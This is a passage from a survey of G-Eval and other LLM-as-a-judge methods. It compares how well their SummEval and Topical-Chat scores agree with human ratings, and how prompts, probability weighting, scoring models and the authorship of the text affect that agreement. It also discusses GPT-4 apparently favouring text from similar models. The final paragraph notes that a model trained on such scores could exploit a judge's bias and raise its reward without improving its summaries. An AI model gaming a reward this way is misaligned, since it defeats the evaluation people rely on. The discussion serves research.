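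Anyone could run this test on G-Eval-4 and UniEval, because GPT-4's responses and UniEval's code are public. Without it, G-Eval-4's lead of 0.121 on relevance looks too large to be mostly luck, while its lead of 0.007 on coherence is too small to be evidence of a real difference. The leads of about 0.06 on consistency and fluency could be real or due to luck.

The other two benchmarks are smaller, so their correlations are less certain. On Topical-Chat's 360 replies, G-Eval-4's coherence correlation is 0.605, with a confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.67 by the standard formula. UniEval's 0.613 is well inside that interval, so the two methods are best regarded as tied on this benchmark. Each part of QAGS has fewer than 240 summaries, so its intervals are wider, at about 0.1 on either side for XSum. G-Eval-4's lead in ρ on XSum is 0.049, about half that margin.

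Narrowing the confidence interval around G-Eval's 0.514 would require more human ratings, because a summary-level correlation needs a human rating for every summary it includes. System-level intervals can be narrowed by scoring more summaries automatically, which gives a better estimate of each system's average score. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports that SummEval intervals became 51% narrower on average when the automatic measures scored each system's summaries of the whole test set instead of only the 100 articles with human ratings.

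## Experiments that change the prompt, the scoring, the model or the author of the text

Liu and colleagues tested parts of G-Eval by scoring SummEval once without the evaluation steps and once without the probability weighting. They also tried a bare request, which asked GPT-4 for a score from 1 to 5 on each dimension without the task introduction, criteria or steps. The table gives summary-level values of Spearman's ρ from the conference version of the paper. The averages in the last column are recalculated from the four dimensions because some of the printed averages are wrong.

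| Version | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Printed average | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full method | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4, no steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4, no weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4, bare request | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
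| GPT-3.5, full method | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| GPT-3.5, no weighting | 0.359 | 0.361 | 0.339 | 0.327 | 0.346 | 0.347 |

GPT-4 achieved most of its agreement with the human raters without the detailed prompt. With the bare request, agreement averaged 0.465, just below UniEval's 0.474. Adding the introduction and criteria raised GPT-4's average to 0.520, and adding the steps raised it to 0.536. This breakdown assumes that the bare request also used 20 weighted answers, which Liu and colleagues do not specify.

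Written criteria also improved agreement with human ratings in a later test with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, used BiGGen-Bench, a benchmark with nine kinds of task, such as instruction following and tool use. Their full prompt included a reference answer and criteria describing each score from 1 to 5. The correlation with human ratings was 0.666 with this prompt, 0.638 without the reference answer, 0.591 without the criteria and 0.487 without either. Describing only the scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five.

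### Evaluation steps and written reasons

Removing the steps lowered GPT-4's ρ by 0.009 (relevance) to 0.023 (fluency). Liu and colleagues conclude that the steps help most with consistency and fluency, but ρ fell more for coherence (0.018) than for consistency (0.014). The fluency result is also doubtful, since the responses they released for it came from a prompt without steps.

Chiang and Lee ran the same comparison with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) and added a significance test. They also changed what the prompt asks the model to write. These are their values of Pearson's r on SummEval, pooled over all 1,600 summaries:

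| Prompt for ChatGPT | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, score only (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| No steps, score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| No steps, score then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| No steps, analysis then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

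The steps significantly raised r on three dimensions and significantly lowered it on fluency, although Kendall's τ for fluency rose slightly, from 0.177 to 0.203.

On Topical-Chat, the steps did not consistently improve agreement with human ratings. They made no significant difference for naturalness, coherence or engagingness. For groundedness, r was lower with the steps (0.311) than without them (0.358), but when Chiang and Lee computed r among the six replies to each conversation and averaged the results, it was higher with the steps (0.685) than without them (0.666).

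Changing the requested output had a much larger effect. Asking for an analysis before the score gave 0.635 on coherence, against 0.450 for G-Eval's prompt and 0.344 for the score-only prompt without steps. ChatGPT mostly replied to the free-answer prompt with a single number, just as it did when told to give only a score, yet these numbers agreed better with the human ratings on three of the four dimensions. Asking for an explanation after the score also helped, although the explanation comes too late to inform the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its score picks one that is easier to defend, but they did not test this.

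G-Eval's prompt was also the more fragile one. At a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1, its coherence correlation fell from 0.450 to 0.356. A drop is unsurprising for a method that averages repeated answers, since a lower temperature makes the answers more alike. But adding a general instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered it too, to 0.325. The analysis-first prompt stayed at 0.589 or above on coherence in both tests, though at the lower temperature its relevance correlation dropped from 0.444 to 0.319. (These extra runs used five answers per summary instead of 20.)

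Newer models benefit less reliably from writing an analysis before scoring. Wu and colleagues compared this approach with G-Eval on SummEval, using a single answer per summary. The analysis raised the average ρ from 0.520 to 0.547 for Mistral Large 2, made almost no difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.537 against 0.536), and lowered it from 0.505 to 0.462 for Command R+. Their version of G-Eval may have been a stronger baseline than the original, because in the examples they print, the model explains its score after giving it, similar to one of Chiang and Lee's improved prompts.

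When the prompt included the criteria and the model answer, Yamauchi and colleagues found that reasoning barely changed GPT-4o's correlation, which was 0.664 without it and 0.666 with it. When they removed both the criteria and the model answer, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487. Reasoning seems to help mainly when the prompt leaves the scoring standard unclear.

Reasoning before scoring can also make a model's scores agree less with human preferences. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four models score pairs of responses and checked whether the response that people preferred got the higher score. With probability-weighted scores, the models did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Once a model has written an argument for one rating, it gives the other ratings little probability, so weighting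 changes the score less. For GPT-4o, reasoning cut the typical spread of the scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%.

Models trained to reason at length have not done better either. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, Phi-4's scores had a correlation of 0.619 with SummEval's coherence ratings, while its reasoning version's had 0.571. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.451 for Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and 0.565 with it off, using the same scoring rubric.

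### Probability weighting

Weighting raised the printed average ρ from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Liu and colleagues had exact probabilities for GPT-3.5 but only noisy estimates for GPT-4, so the model isn't the only difference between the two tests.

For GPT-4, weighting also lowered the average Kendall's τ from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the many ties in GPT-4's unweighted scores. This explanation is incomplete, because replacing a tie with a random guess lowers τ_b on average but not plain τ. They do not say which version they used, but the drop is much easier to explain if it was τ_b.

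Suppose GPT-4 gives four of an article's 16 summaries a 2, eight a 3 and four a 4. Then 40 of the 120 pairs are tied. If it orders 64 of the other 80 pairs correctly, and the human ratings have no ties,

$$\tau_b = \frac{64 - 16}{\sqrt{120 \times 80}} = 0.49$$

Now suppose weighting keeps the order of those 80 pairs and orders 23 of the 40 tied pairs correctly. This is slightly better than chance, so the scores have improved, and plain τ rises from 0.40 to 0.45. But τ_b falls from 0.49 to 0.45, because its denominator is now 120.

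Ties also raise Spearman's ρ, but less. In this example, breaking the ties at random would lower τ_b by about 18% and ρ by about 8%. GPT-4's ρ rose despite this effect, which suggests that the weighted scores contain some extra information.

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this more directly. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs. In those pairs, the weighted score was higher for the better response 72% of the time. Weighting raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 84% to 88%. Across all models and settings, the weighted score did better than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

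Yamauchi and colleagues also found that averaging sampled answers improved agreement with human ratings. With five answers from GPT-4o, the mean had a correlation of 0.666 with human ratings, compared with 0.648 for the median, 0.647 for the most frequent score and 0.635 for a single answer at temperature 0. The mean also had the highest correlation with Llama 3.1 70B, at 0.641 compared with 0.593 for the single answer.

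On SummEval itself, the benefit of averaging 20 answers is less clear. Wu and colleagues ran G-Eval with Claude 3 Sonnet and got an average ρ of 0.484 from 20 answers and 0.487 from one. Using 20 answers raised ρ for coherence from 0.454 to 0.526 but lowered it for consistency from 0.571 to 0.470. The drop in consistency may have occurred because human raters gave most summaries nearly perfect consistency scores. A single answer that gives most of them a 5 matches these ties, while an average of 20 answers separates the summaries by small and often meaningless amounts. Scoring one dimension took about 45 hours with 20 answers and two hours with one.

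*SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested G-Eval on pep talks and recommendations for users of a to-do list app. For pep talks, ρ was 0.19 with weighting and 0.41 without. For recommendations, it was −0.53 with weighting and −0.55 without, so G-Eval tended to rank the models in the opposite order to people. None of these correlations is statistically significant, because with only 11 models to rank, a correlation has to exceed about 0.6 in either direction. The 0.48 and 0.57 that the paper reports for its own rival method aren't significant either.

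When researchers read a model's probabilities for each score directly, a single space can affect the results more than the evaluation steps do. G-Eval's form ends with a colon, and many models would put a space between it and the number. Guo and colleagues compared using the probability of "3" with using that of a space followed by "3", and likewise for the other scores, in 28 combinations of model and dimension. Leaving out the space lowered the correlation with the human ratings in 19 combinations, by up to 0.22, and raised it in nine, by up to 0.08.

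### The scoring model

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the average ρ on SummEval by more than any change to GPT-4's prompt or scoring. Wu and colleagues ran G-Eval with some models from 2024. Each run used one answer at temperature 0 and Chiang and Lee's corrected fluency prompt, so the closest comparison is with GPT-4 without weighting.

| Scoring model | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
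|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.484 | 0.670 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 0.536 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.593 | 0.429 | 0.520 | 0.538 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4, no weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.519 |
| Command R+ | 0.506 | 0.612 | 0.468 | 0.431 | 0.505 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.454 | 0.571 | 0.470 | 0.452 | 0.487 |

The models have similar averages but differ widely on individual dimensions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far ahead of GPT-4 on consistency and well behind it on coherence, while Mistral Large 2 has the opposite pattern. The choice of model therefore depends on whether the user cares more about factual errors or organization.

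On Topical-Chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.688 and Mistral Large 2 averaged 0.654, compared with GPT-4's 0.588. Much of the gain is in groundedness, where they reached 0.795 and 0.814, compared with GPT-4's 0.551. Some of the gain could be due to the prompts, which Wu and colleagues took from Chiang and Lee because the originals were unavailable.

Wu and colleagues were proposing a rival method, SEEval, in which the model first explains the rating task in its own words. SEEval had a higher average than G-Eval with all three newer models, at 0.562 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.564 for Mistral Large 2 and 0.521 for Command R+. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so G-Eval may be able to do better with these models than it did in these runs.

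More recent tests mostly use prompts other than G-Eval's, so they are better evidence about models as judges than about G-Eval. In *SLMJury*, Phi-4's four SummEval correlations average 0.520, so a small open model now does about as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, although the two studies may have calculated the correlations differently. Phi-4's lowest correlation was 0.423, for fluency.

Newer and larger models are not always better judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports an average correlation of 0.236 for GPT-5.2 with a rubric, less than half of Qwen3-32B's. Much of the difference comes from one result, a correlation of −0.344 for content on one test set.

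Agreement also depends a great deal on what is being rated. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, gave Qwen3-32B the instructions written for human raters and got a Kendall correlation of 0.334 for the helpfulness of chatbot replies but 0.025 for whether programmers accepted a code suggestion. In *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 Mini rated 200 summaries of computer code, and the Spearman correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.722 for fluency and 0.167 for conciseness. Pearson's r for conciseness was 0.827, possibly because a few very wordy summaries dominated it.

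### Who wrote the text

All the summaries in SummEval are older than GPT-3.5, so the benchmark cannot be used to test whether GPT-4 favors text from models like itself. To study this, Liu and colleagues used a collection of news summaries by freelance writers, which annotators had compared with GPT-3.5's. They grouped the pairs by whether the annotators preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or rated the two equal, and had GPT-4 score all the summaries.

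GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score than the human summaries in all three groups, including the one where annotators preferred the human summaries. The gaps are small, since all six averages are between 3.75 and 4. GPT-4's scores also matched the annotators' preferences to some extent, because it scored the human summaries higher in the group where annotators preferred them than in the group where annotators preferred GPT-3.5's.

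One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that good summaries are hard to judge. The annotators barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), so different annotators might have divided the pairs quite differently. The mismatch between GPT-4's scores and their judgments is therefore less troubling. But the low agreement does not explain why GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher in every group, unless those summaries really were slightly better overall.

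Other evidence suggests that models agree less with people about good summaries. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score summaries from 12 of SummEval's systems, using their own prompts, which asked for a reason before the score. For each system, they calculated the average human rating and the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings across the system's 100 summaries. Across the 12 systems, the correlation between these two numbers was −0.96 for relevance and −0.84 for fluency, so GPT-4 tended to agree less with people about the systems they rated higher.

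This may be partly a statistical effect. If nearly all of a system's summaries have high ratings, the ratings vary little, and even a good judge's scores will have a low correlation with them. BARTScore showed the same pattern on coherence, at −0.92, so the problem is not specific to models like GPT-4. But Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4 also had trouble comparing similar systems. It agreed with people about which of two systems was better in 56 of 66 pairs, averaged over the four dimensions, but in only about 7 of the 11 closest pairs.

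The other explanation is that a model may use the same criteria for a good summary when it writes and when it scores. GPT-4 was scoring summaries by GPT-3.5 rather than its own, so this explanation requires the two models to use similar criteria, which Liu and colleagues assume. Their experiment cannot separate such a bias from a real difference in quality. Separating the two would require texts by several unrelated models, matched for quality by reliable human ratings.

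Agreement between two automatic judges would not settle the question either, because the judges could share a bias. This is a risk in *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), where GPT-4o and GPT-5, both made by OpenAI, rank 24 summarization models in nearly the same order.

Liu and colleagues were most concerned about using such scores as a training reward. A bias of a fifth of a point hardly matters when comparing systems whose scores are far apart. In training, however, a model changes in whatever direction raises its score, so it could learn to exploit the bias instead of writing better summaries. Human feedback may reduce this risk. Ryan and colleagues combined automatic measures, including model judges, using around 80 human ratings to set the weights, and found that the combined score worked as well as a reward based on checkable answers.
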